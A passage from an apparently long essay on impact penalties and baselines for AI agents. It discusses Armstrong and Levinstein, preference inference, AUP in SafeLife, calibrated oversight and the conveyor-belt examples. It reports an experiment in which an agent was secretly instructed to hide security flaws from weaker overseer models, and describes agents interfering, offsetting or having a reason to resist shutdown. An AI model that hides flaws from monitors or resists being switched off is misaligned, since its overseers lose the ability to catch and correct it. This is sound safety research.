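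This measure has the advantage over the Hamming distance that translating hot, rainy and windy into Miller's variables leaves R the same. The translation only relabels the combinations, and R compares the probability of each combination separately, without measuring how far apart two combinations are. But if both outcomes are certain, R is 1 whenever they differ at all, just like the drastic distance. So although the measure can distinguish a rigged election from an unlucky breakfast, it can't distinguish one timetable repair from another.

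R also depends on how detailed the description is. Suppose the designer adds nine yes-or-no variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss and unaffected by the rigging. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations then has a probability of 1/1,024 if the AI is off. Rigging the election doubles the probability of half of them and reduces the others to 0, so R falls from 0.5 to about 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein want many variables so that the AI can't easily evade them all, but with this formula the additional variables lower R for the same act. They offer the formula only as one possibility and mention that softer versions could work. For example, adding up the differences in probability over all combinations and halving the total gives 0.5 with or without the nine extra variables.

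The proposal needs little information about people if its purpose is to prevent an AI from taking over the world. One of the suggested variables is the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, which hardly anyone cares about. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. They don't have to be well defined. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be the signal on a particular wire, whatever that wire carries in other possible worlds. But the designer must leave out variables too closely tied to whether the AI is switched on, such as its electricity consumption. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, say that the variables must be ones humanity cares about. That is true if the measure also has to protect a vase, because breaking one has no predictable effect on variables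 such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

Armstrong and Levinstein's second proposal includes human concerns more directly. It replaces the variables with a large set of utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every possible future, and checks that knowing whether the AI is on makes little expected difference to any of them. They suggest having an AI choose a set that probably contains everything people may care about, then adding more functions as a precaution. Including too many is safer than including too few, because extra functions can only make the agent more cautious, while a missing one may leave something unprotected. However, Armstrong and Levinstein concede that news of an AI having done anything might affect economic policy or the development of AI, in which case the AI might have no useful low-impact action.

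### What the state of a room reveals

People's surroundings already contain evidence of what they care about. If a vase has stood for years in the middle of a busy room, the people who use the room have probably taken care not to knock it over. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019).

In their example, Alice has been walking about a room with a fragile vase in the middle. She asks a robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The robot sees only the room as it is now, and asks which preferences would have made Alice likely to leave it in this state. It assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of features,

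reward(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

where the features f include the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet. The probability of the present state s₀, given weights θ, is the sum over all the histories that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The algorithm assumes that Alice usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. It looks for weights that make the present state probable, using a prior that favours moderate weights.

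A simplified calculation shows why an intact vase is informative. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and half of her quickest routes would have broken the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance that it would survive is (1/2)^5, or 1/32. If she did care, the chance is close to 1. A robot that initially considered both equally likely should now be about 97% confident that she cares. Walking on a carpet leaves no trace, so the robot can infer little from the state of the room about whether she likes carpets.

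The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified and plans with the total. Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability and with a simple penalty on any change in the features.

| World | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Toy train moving along a track | Failed | Passed | Passed |
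| Apples to pick, with no task specified | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Train that needs a battery, with a reward only for reaching the door | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The agent with the simple penalty broke the toy train immediately, because that kept the train's location from changing. Here the world would have moved away from the baseline even if the agent had done nothing, so a badly chosen feature gave the agent a reason to cause damage. The inference algorithm had the same feature but gave it no weight, because a preference about the train's location did not help explain the state of the room.

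The algorithm failed with the last vase when the robot was given Alice's starting position, because from there she would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it. When the robot considered every possible starting position, it avoided the vase, because some of those positions would have taken her past it. Other preferences leave no such evidence. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

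This method uses information about people both to learn the weights and to choose the features. The robot learns the weights from what Alice has left behind, without asking her anything. The researchers told the robot how its world works and chose the features by hand, including "number of broken vases". Because that feature only counts vases, the robot can't treat an heirloom differently from a cheap vase. If each vase had its own feature, the robot still couldn't tell them apart unless Alice had taken more trouble to avoid one of them.

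The robot also treats the inferred weights as a goal, so errors in them are more dangerous than errors in a penalty. In the battery world, the robot saw that a battery was gone and the train was running, and inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries. It put the remaining battery in the train, which satisfied both supposed wishes, but if there had been a bin nearby, it might have been able to satisfy the second by throwing the battery away. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

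In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features with a learned encoder, a program that compresses an observation into a few numbers. They also trained models to infer which actions probably led to a given state. Their algorithm reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state. That state came from an agent that had already mastered the skill, so the result doesn't show that the method could learn what matters to people from an ordinary room.

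### Asking which features may change

A robot that can't infer whether a change is acceptable could ask the user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, give the example of a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. By default, the robot may change only the features that the user has explicitly permitted. It starts from the best plan that has no unapproved side effects, and can ask the user one question about whether some other side effects are allowed.

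The robot chooses its query by minimax regret, which means it asks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest. For each set of permissions the user might have in mind, the regret is the difference between what the robot could have achieved if it had known them all and what it can achieve after hearing the answer. The method requires no prior over the user's wishes. Zhang and colleagues also found a way to choose such queries without an exhaustive search.

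Sometimes every plan has a side effect that the user hasn't approved. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the robot in this situation keep asking the user until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, using as few queries as possible on average. Their methods need fewer queries than simple greedy rules and less computation than trying every order.

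The robot might need to ask only a few questions. For example, suppose one route to the switch dirties the carpet, and the only other route requires moving a box and leaving a door open. Each change has an independent 50% chance of being acceptable. If the robot asks about the carpet first, half the time it needs no further questions. Otherwise it asks about the box, and then about the door only if it may move the box. It asks 1.75 questions on average, compared with 2.25 if it starts with the box and 3 if it asks about everything.

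Twenty more ornaments in the building would not raise any of these numbers if no useful route disturbed them. This is good evidence for the middle view, because the robot learns only the preferences that affect its choice of plan, and these may be a very small part of what the user wants. For example, if the robot can also move a box back, the user never has to explain how much she would mind if it stayed where the robot had put it.

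But the robot can only ask about features it represents, so it would never ask about a carpet missing from its model. A more detailed representation can also lead to more questions. If the robot represents the carpet as nine tiles and its route crosses three of them, it may have to ask three questions where a person would expect one. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this type of research generally assumes the agent's representation makes sense to the user, and that finding such representations is largely an open problem. The permissions are also yes-or-no, so a user who would allow a small mark on the carpet to prevent a fire, but not to save the robot two seconds, can't give a simple answer.

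### Learning a representation without asking anyone

An agent might also learn its representation from experience, without a list of features or any questions. Armstrong and Levinstein considered letting an AI form its own concept of low impact in one type of situation and extend it to another. The difficulty is that a concept such as "nothing happens in the first situation, and a nuclear war starts in the second" fits everything the AI has seen in the first. This concept looks as artificial as "Minnesotan", but they found no easy way to rule out such concepts in general. Whether a learned representation is good enough is therefore partly an empirical question.

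SafeLife, a test environment by Wainwright and Eckersley, made such experiments possible on a larger scale. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. It might be rewarded for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The side effects to avoid are changes to green patterns, which the reward ignores. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by coming close to it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) stated that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in such large, changing worlds.

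*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner and colleagues, adapted AUP to SafeLife, whose worlds have too many states (billions) to draw a separate random reward for each one. Instead, they had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, then trained an encoder to compress each view of the grid into a single number from which another network could reconstruct the view as well as possible. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward from different states, then 3.9 million steps learning its real task with a penalty for changing that ability.

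The table compares the result with that of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes an agent that received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Penalty on every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
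| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, although neither its reward nor its encoder singled out the green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve. If so, the single auxiliary goal was a poor proxy that still correlated with what mattered.

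The simple penalty did well in the three worlds without random changes because cells were already suitable variables there, and the number of changed cells was closely related to the damage the researchers measured. When the world kept changing by itself, the penalty failed and the agent wandered erratically. AUP also gave the agent more freedom to move crates it could put back later.

AUP's failures make it hard to know how far the results will carry over. AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, although extra rewards had helped in the small gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain the difference. A large enough penalty weight made the agent stop moving. In the main experiments, each agent was tested on the same eight worlds it had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds, although an encoder that produced 16 numbers still showed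 promise when every run took place in a new world.

Turner and colleagues also replaced the trained encoder with a random formula. This reduced side effects only slightly on most tasks, which suggests that the encoder's structure helped. Their account of the task with randomly appearing cells is inconsistent. They write in one place that the random formula did extremely poorly, and in another that it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of the side effects.

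The encoder receives no information about what anyone wants, but the experiment still depended on human choices. The game's designers divided the world into cells, and the researchers tuned the method's settings on one of the four tasks. People also decided what counts as damage. SafeLife can calculate a side-effect score for every type of cell, but focuses on the green ones. Burden and colleagues point out that an agent can get a worse score for growing extra green cells than for destroying all of them. They think whether this is right depends on what the cells represent and on one's moral philosophy.

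An encoder trained to reconstruct views will also tend to keep whatever takes up a lot of the view. In a house, that might be the furniture and the light from the windows, while leaving out a small heirloom on a shelf would add almost nothing to the reconstruction error. If the encoder does leave it out, the agent can protect the heirloom only by luck, for example when the movement that would break it would also overturn the shelf.

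### Calibrating an imperfect penalty

Even if a penalty misses some damage, designers might be able to adjust its weight by observing what goes wrong, as Overman and Bayati do in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In their version of AUP, a main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. A group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models or any other scoring functions, then scores the same actions. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a cautious baseline action.

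The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ. Afterwards it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which expresses how undesirable the result was, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of loss the designer is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a full loss raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so one full loss cancels out 19 harmless actions.

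Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system choose the baseline action in every state. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations come up, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them.

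It assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, that the system observes each loss, and that the overseers give every other action a penalty above zero. The last condition can fail when features are missing. If a harmful action looks exactly like the baseline to every overseer, Δ is 0 and no value of λ will stop the system from taking it.

If the overseers notice only a slight difference, the guarantee still limits how often harm occurs, but the system becomes less useful. Suppose a harmful action is worth at most 1 point more than the baseline. If the overseers give every harmful action a penalty of at least 0.5, a weight of 2 rules them all out. If the smallest such penalty is 0.01, the weight may have to rise to 100. That weight also blocks a harmless action worth 1 point more than the baseline if its penalty is just 0.05. How much useful work remains therefore depends on how well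 the overseers can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

An experiment on 300 real software problems shows the difference. An AI agent wrote three solutions to each problem, each with a different amount of effort, and in about half of the cases the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers. Each received the proposed change and four randomly chosen files, with instructions to flag anything suspicious or inconsistent with the rest of the code.

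| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration worked well, since the rate of flaws stayed close to or below these targets. The overseers seem to have contributed little, though. Choosing the most thorough solution in a randomly selected one out of 11 cases, and the least thorough one in the rest, would also give a flaw rate of 5% and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The overseers' scores added less than one percentage point, or two or three problems. But setting up the random rule would require knowing the 55% figure in advance, which the calibrated system doesn't need. It also stayed within about two percentage points of its target when the researchers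 raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through.

In a second experiment, an agent played text adventures in which human annotators had marked ethical violations. The overseers had more specific instructions this time, with each of the five watching for one concern, such as harm or dishonesty. With a target of 15% in one game, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 without any penalty. Randomly mixing the unrestricted agent with the safest choices would have earned about 46 at the same rate of violations. At a target of 5%, however, the system did no better than such a mixture. There were only ten runs at each setting and the rewards varied widely, so this is weak evidence that telling overseers what people care about improves oversight.

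The guarantee also covers only the losses the designer has chosen to count. If only broken vases count, λ will keep falling while the agent dirties the rug, because every action that leaves the vases whole is treated as harmless. Overman and Bayati note that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. In the text adventures, the annotators' categories determined both the losses and the baseline. The games had no option to do nothing, so the researchers used the action with the fewest marked violations as the baseline.

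## What the change is compared with

Most impact penalties, unlike the one in the text adventures, use a baseline that seems to require no moral judgment, such as the world as the agent found it or as it would have become without the agent. If one of these baselines were neutral, at least one of the designer's choices would not depend on what the task author cares about. Whether a baseline is neutral is a separate question from which variables to use, since two designers can describe the world with the same variables and still choose different baselines.

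### Three baselines

Let I(s) be the state that follows state s if the agent does nothing for one step, and let Iᵗ(s) be the state that follows if it does nothing for t steps. For an agent that started in state s₀ and has now taken t steps, the usual candidates are:

starting state: b = s₀

inaction: b = Iᵗ(s₀)

stepwise inaction: b = I(sₜ₋₁)

The starting-state baseline is the world at the moment the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until its last step and then done nothing. If chance plays a part, the two inaction baselines are probability distributions over states.

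In a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, I(s) is always s, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. They differ when other people, machines or the weather also change things.

### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues built two small worlds around a conveyor belt to show what can go wrong. In the first, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

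With the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the sushi to stop the customer from eating it. Once the sushi is eaten, nobody can reach any state that contains it, and the penalty includes this loss whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues call the agent's behaviour interference. The inaction baseline prevents it, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the agent isn't penalised for the loss.

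In the second world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent takes the vase off, collects the points and then puts the vase back, which is called offsetting. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline for as long as it lasts. If the penalty is 2 points per step of deviation, the agent loses 30 of its 50 points when the vase survives for 15 steps, but only 8 when it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 4.

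Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Low impact* describes the same problem on a larger scale. An AI system that has to cure cancer with minimum impact might keep the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure.

The stepwise baseline avoids both faults in these worlds. The customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent skips its last step. The agent is penalized for moving the vase only once, when it receives the reward, because from the next step on the vase is off the belt in the baseline too.

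The table gives the results for penalties that count lost states or changes in attainable goals. It includes the world in which a box can get stuck in a corner.

| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Vase on the belt | Passed | Failed in most versions | Passed |
| Box near a corner | Passed | Passed | Passed |

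Of the six versions tested with the inaction baseline in the vase world, four put the vase back, one did so some of the time, and one never did. The last counted only losses and ignored how long it takes to reach a state. Taking a vase off a belt removes no options, so this version had no penalty to offset. The deviation measure can therefore hide a fault in the baseline.

An agent with no penalty also did well in both conveyor-belt worlds. An agent with the simpler penalty for being unable to return to the start did well in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline. It could never return to the start in that world, so it always received the maximum penalty, and taking the dish did not reduce it. But Krakovna and colleagues found that the stepwise baseline, combined with either of the more sensitive measures, did well in every world in the table.

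### The open door and the moving car

Two years later, in their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline instead because of a case in which the agent ought to undo something.

An agent has to go to the shop, and must open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simplest stepwise penalty would miss this, because the vase is still standing just after the agent opens the door, and by the time it falls, its fall is what happens by default. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. The penalty compares the predicted future after the agent's action with the predicted future after doing nothing:

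penalty = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · d(Iᵏ(s), Iᵏ(b))

The sum is over k = 0, 1, 2, …, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The formula here simplifies the one in the earlier paper, which sums reachabilities or attainable values in the same way.

With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. A measure that counts gains as well as losses would even penalize the agent a second time for closing the door, because doing so saves a vase that would otherwise break. The inaction baseline gives the right incentive, because the vase is intact in the world where the agent never left the house.

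*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that has to drive down a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian on it. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome, so the stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

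Doing nothing can also be dangerous when the agent has done nothing wrong. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent driving on a motorway, where letting go of the controls would probably cause a crash. Comparing with inaction from the first moment does not help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was already moving, because the baseline is then a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also spill in a crash.

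A better baseline for a car would be to keep following the road. A designer can program that, but it doesn't apply to a surgical robot or a timetable program, and Krakovna and colleagues expect such a baseline to be hard to define for tasks in general. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy for each case, but say this takes time and isn't always feasible. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy to stand in for doing nothing, which could encode what should normally happen. Both proposals might work well on a motorway, but someone has to supply the knowledge of what counts as normal driving.

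Naiff and Goel consider a compromise between the two inaction baselines. The agent plans several steps at once and compares the result with doing nothing for that period. It then has a reason to close a door it has just opened, but no reason to reverse something it did long ago. They think this may be desirable because people make decisions that rely on old changes, and reversing those changes could do severe harm. If a scheduler moved a lecture in October, for example, students may have taken jobs around the new time by December. But the designer has to choose the length of the period, and the harm from a reversal depends on how quickly the students adapt rather than on the scheduler.

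### A definition of interference

The future-task paper also formally defines interference. Besides the auxiliary reward for keeping later tasks achievable, the method uses a baseline policy, a rule for the agent's default behavior, such as doing nothing. The agent should depart from this default only for the sake of its current task.

To test for this, the definition sets the task reward to zero. Let W(π) be the total auxiliary reward that an agent then collects by following policy π, with later rewards discounted, and let π₀ be the baseline policy. The auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if, for some policy π,

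W(π) > W(π₀)

In other words, an agent with no task to do could still gain by doing something other than the default.

A world with two states is enough to produce the problem. By default the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can never return, but the agent can keep it in state 0. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by holding the world back whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the later task requires state 0 or state 1. With γ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless a task requiring state 1 is at least 100 times as likely. From state 0 it can still serve either task, so it has a strong reason to stop the world from moving on. If state 0 is "the sushi is on the belt" and state 1 is "the customer has eaten it", the agent will keep the customer hungry.

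The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy all along. Suppose a later task would take the real agent n steps from where it is now, and the second agent n′ steps. In a world without chance events, the real agent's credit for that task is

γ^max(n, n′)

The real agent gets the credit that the slower of the two agents would earn. If the real agent needs 5 steps and the second agent 10, the credit is γ¹⁰, so being faster than the default earns no extra credit. If the task requires the sushi and the customer would have eaten it by default, the credit is 0 whatever the real agent does, so the agent has no reason to take the dish. This provably removes the incentive to interfere, because the credit can never exceed γ^n′, and an agent that follows the baseline policy gets exactly that for every task.

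Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in four small worlds, including one where the agent had to collect two coins with two boxes in the way. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interferences | Vase in the way: side effects | Box: side effects | Two coins: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
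| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline policy made a difference only in the sushi world. Nothing moves by itself in the other three, so there was nothing to interfere with. A neural network that estimated the future-task reward did less well than the exact calculation but showed the same pattern. Adding the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per run and left side effects unchanged. In a larger world with three coins, where the exact calculation ran out of memory, the agent using the network caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without the auxiliary reward.

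The proof does not cover chance events, and Krakovna and colleagues explain why these are difficult. Suppose someone is about to walk into a room, and such visitors knock over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over all cases doesn't separate these two kinds of case. The agent would have to compare its result with what would have happened on this particular occasion, and Krakovna and colleagues find it unclear how to do that outside a simulation, where a programmer can replay the same random numbers.

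### A recent system that uses the stepwise baseline

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline despite the case of the open door. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, use it for an agent in a small grid of squares, modelled on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It is also penalised when it becomes less able to pursue random goals, as in the version of AUP that ignores gains.

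Tong and colleagues reject the starting state as a baseline because it might penalise changes the agent did not cause. They also reject a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, because the penalty for a single act can keep accumulating. The stepwise baseline counts each effect once and never penalises doing nothing.

That last property causes a problem when someone is trapped in the vat. In one of the worlds, the vat stands on the shortest path to the goal. An agent without a side-effect penalty smashed through it, freeing the person in 98.7% of runs. With the penalty, this fell to 0.3%. The person stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so that outcome counts as normal under this baseline. Tong and colleagues brought the rescue rate back up to 99.8% by adding a separate reward for improving the other person's situation, estimated from what the agent could do in that person's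 place.

Their worlds test the baseline itself only mildly, because the trapped person never moves and nothing else changes unless the agent acts, so no wind can come through an open door. But the results show that a penalty can satisfy all the reasons given for the stepwise baseline and still discourage the one change that anyone watching would want.

### The timetable from tomorrow's point of view

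The university's two repairs show how much the baseline alone can matter. Repair A, which moves the lecture, disturbs 120 student timetable entries, and repair B, which moves the three seminars, disturbs 30.

Now suppose that if the clash is still there at midnight, a university program will automatically move the lecture exactly as A does. Compared with what would happen anyway, A changes nothing. B makes 150 entries differ from that default, 120 because it leaves the lecture where it was and 30 because it moves the seminars.

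The office might also define doing nothing as never having installed the scheduling program. In that case, a clerk would have dealt with the clash during the day and, let us say, chosen B.

| Timetable used for comparison | Repair A | Repair B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 120 | 30 | B |
| Tomorrow's, after the automatic rule | 0 | 150 | A |
| The one the clerk would have made | 150 | 0 | B |

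All three rows use the same variables and the same Hamming distance. Any repair counts as no change if it is used as the baseline, so choosing the baseline freely is as permissive as choosing the variables freely. In practice, though, there are far fewer plausible baselines than plausible redescriptions, and an office can list three or four and argue about them.

Under the stepwise baseline, either repair can have the smaller penalty. Without rollouts, the baseline compares each repair with the timetable a moment later, which is still today's, so B has the smaller penalty. With rollouts that look past midnight, A may have the smaller one. Suppose the program uses the discounted sum above with γ at 0.99, and midnight is eight hours away. With ten-minute steps, midnight is 48 steps ahead, and the penalties are about 46 for A and 104 for B. With one-minute steps, midnight is 480 steps ahead,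 and the penalties are about 119 for A and 31 for B. The length of a step therefore affects which students must rearrange their week. Adjusting γ to the step length would remove this effect, but someone would still have to decide how much today's timetable counts relative to tomorrow's.

### Does causation settle the choice?

The best argument for a neutral baseline is that a penalty should cover only what the agent causes. Krakovna defends this view in the discussion of her post. A reader had suggested that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, what should not. Krakovna replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, whether or not it should happen, and is there to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies, that death is not part of the agent's impact. Specifying what should happen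 would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

This answers the sushi case well and gives the inaction baseline a justification that the starting state lacks. What would happen without the agent is also a question of fact, because the midnight rule and the clerk's habits don't depend on which answer anyone would prefer.

But the comparison is undefined until someone defines "without the agent". Armstrong and Levinstein compare with a world in which the AI was never switched on, while most later work compares with an agent that is present but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that these differ slightly, since an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. In the timetable example, they lead to different outcomes. The clerk stays at home if the office has a program, even an idle one, so the midnight rule applies and the result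 is A. If there is no program, the clerk comes in and the result is B. The future-task paper acknowledges that the right baseline policy may not be obvious and leaves the question to later work.

Turner said in the same discussion that people are already steering the world towards their goals, and he thinks each baseline makes a different assumption about how to use that information. The starting-state baseline fits a home whose owner has put everything where she wants it. The inaction baseline fits a restaurant where people want the sushi to keep moving and customers to eat it. Neither assumption is true everywhere, and a designer who chooses between them is relying on a belief about the people involved.

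The two conveyor belts make this clearer because, apart from the reward, they work in much the same way, with an object moving towards a point where it will be lost for good. If an agent's only task is to cross the room, most owners would be glad if it lifted a vase off the belt in passing, but most customers would object if it did the same with their sushi. The agent can't tell from the transitions between states which case it is in. A defender of the inaction baseline can reply that an impact penalty is meant to stop an agent from doing damage, not to make it helpful. That is reasonable for a safeguard, but it gives up part of the original hope that the smallest change would also be the solution the task author would prefer.

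### What the task itself can reveal

Offsetting raises a similar difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues say that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. An agent that opened the door only to get to the shop should close it again, but an agent that took the vase off the belt to keep it intact should not then break it. Lindner and colleagues explain that the reward often doesn't reflect this distinction because designers reward a sign of success, such as the vase leaving the belt, rather than the consequences that made the task worth doing.

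One solution is to use the inaction baseline and rewrite the task reward. If the agent earns points for every step the vase is intact, it will leave the vase alone as long as these points exceed the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues think this is a fair thing to ask of a designer, who has to specify what the agent should do but doesn't have to list everything it should avoid.

Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects of reaching the rewarded states. Many tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows desirable offsetting and prevents undesirable offsetting.

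Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, if rewards are rare. This handles both examples without any statement of purpose. The agent earns its reward when the vase leaves the belt, so from then on the vase is off the belt in the baseline. The agent earns nothing for opening the door, so the door is still closed in the baseline, and the agent closes it.

This is the best evidence that a task's structure can determine the baseline, since the timing of a reward is part of the formal task. But the method depends on the designer having timed the rewards to match the task's purposes. If the agent also gets a point for leaving the house, the open door becomes part of the new baseline, and the agent has no reason to stop the wind from breaking the vase. Similarly, if a kitchen robot earns its reward for serving the soup while the stove is still on, the new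 baseline includes the lit stove, and the robot has no reason to turn it off.

A designer can therefore learn a lot from the task alone. If nothing changes unless the agent acts, the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same, and only the stepwise baseline needs separate thought. If stopping halfway would be dangerous, as on the motorway, the designer can see from a model of the environment that doing nothing is a poor default, as long as someone has said which outcomes count as dangerous. Well-placed rewards can indicate which results the agent should leave in place.

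The midnight rule is harder. The faculty board may have agreed on it last week and already told the students, in which case tomorrow's timetable is the sensible comparison and B would overturn a decision. Or the rule may be an old fallback that nobody remembers, and the office may have asked for a repair precisely to stop it from taking effect. The lessons, the reward and the program that runs at midnight are the same in both cases, so the scheduler can't use them to determine which timetable to measure changes from.

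## Whether the representation of a formal task shows what its author cares about

The midnight rule left open which timetable to compare with, but the scheduler already had its variables, in a file of lessons, times and rooms. Formal tasks usually come with variables, such as the columns of a database or the symbols of a logic problem, so a solver can count changes in them without choosing its own representation. If the task author chose those variables, the count might already reflect what the author cares about, and a minimal-change rule would then need no other model of the author. How well the variables show what the author cares about depends on who chose them and why.

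### One address in forty rows

A mail-order shop has a program that finds contradictions in its database and removes them with as few changes as possible. It finds a customer whose address is in Leeds but whose depot and delivery zone are for Bristol. She has since moved to Bristol, and a recent message from her gives the new address. The program can update the address, or it can keep the old one and change the depot and zone to those for Leeds.

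| Where the shop stores the address | Cells changed by correcting the address | Cells changed by switching depot and zone | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each of her 40 orders | 40 | 2 | Switching depot and zone |
| Once, in a table of customers | 1 | 2 | Correcting the address |

With the first layout, the program sends her parcels to a house she has left. As long as the 40 copies agree, anyone can work out either layout from the other, so they contain the same information. The difference comes from a hidden weight. Counting changed cells amounts to calculating

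d(s, b) = Σ kᵢ · [fact i differs]

where kᵢ is the number of cells that hold fact i, and the bracket is 1 if the fact differs between s and b and 0 if it doesn't. In the first layout, the address has a weight of 40 and the depot a weight of 1. Nobody at the shop decided that changing an address is 40 times as serious as changing a depot. A programmer may have repeated the address only because this made it faster to print labels.

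But each row may instead record where the shop sent that parcel. The 40 cells would then hold 40 facts about the past, and overwriting them would falsify the shop's records. In that case 40 is a reasonable count, and the best repair is probably to add a new address for future orders and leave the old rows unchanged. The cells can have the same values in both cases, but a column heading such as "sent to", or asking the person who packs the parcels, would help to tell the cases apart.

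### Variables that the solver adds

Programs that solve logic problems often add variables that the problem's author has never seen. These variables stand for parts of a long formula, which makes the formula easier to process.

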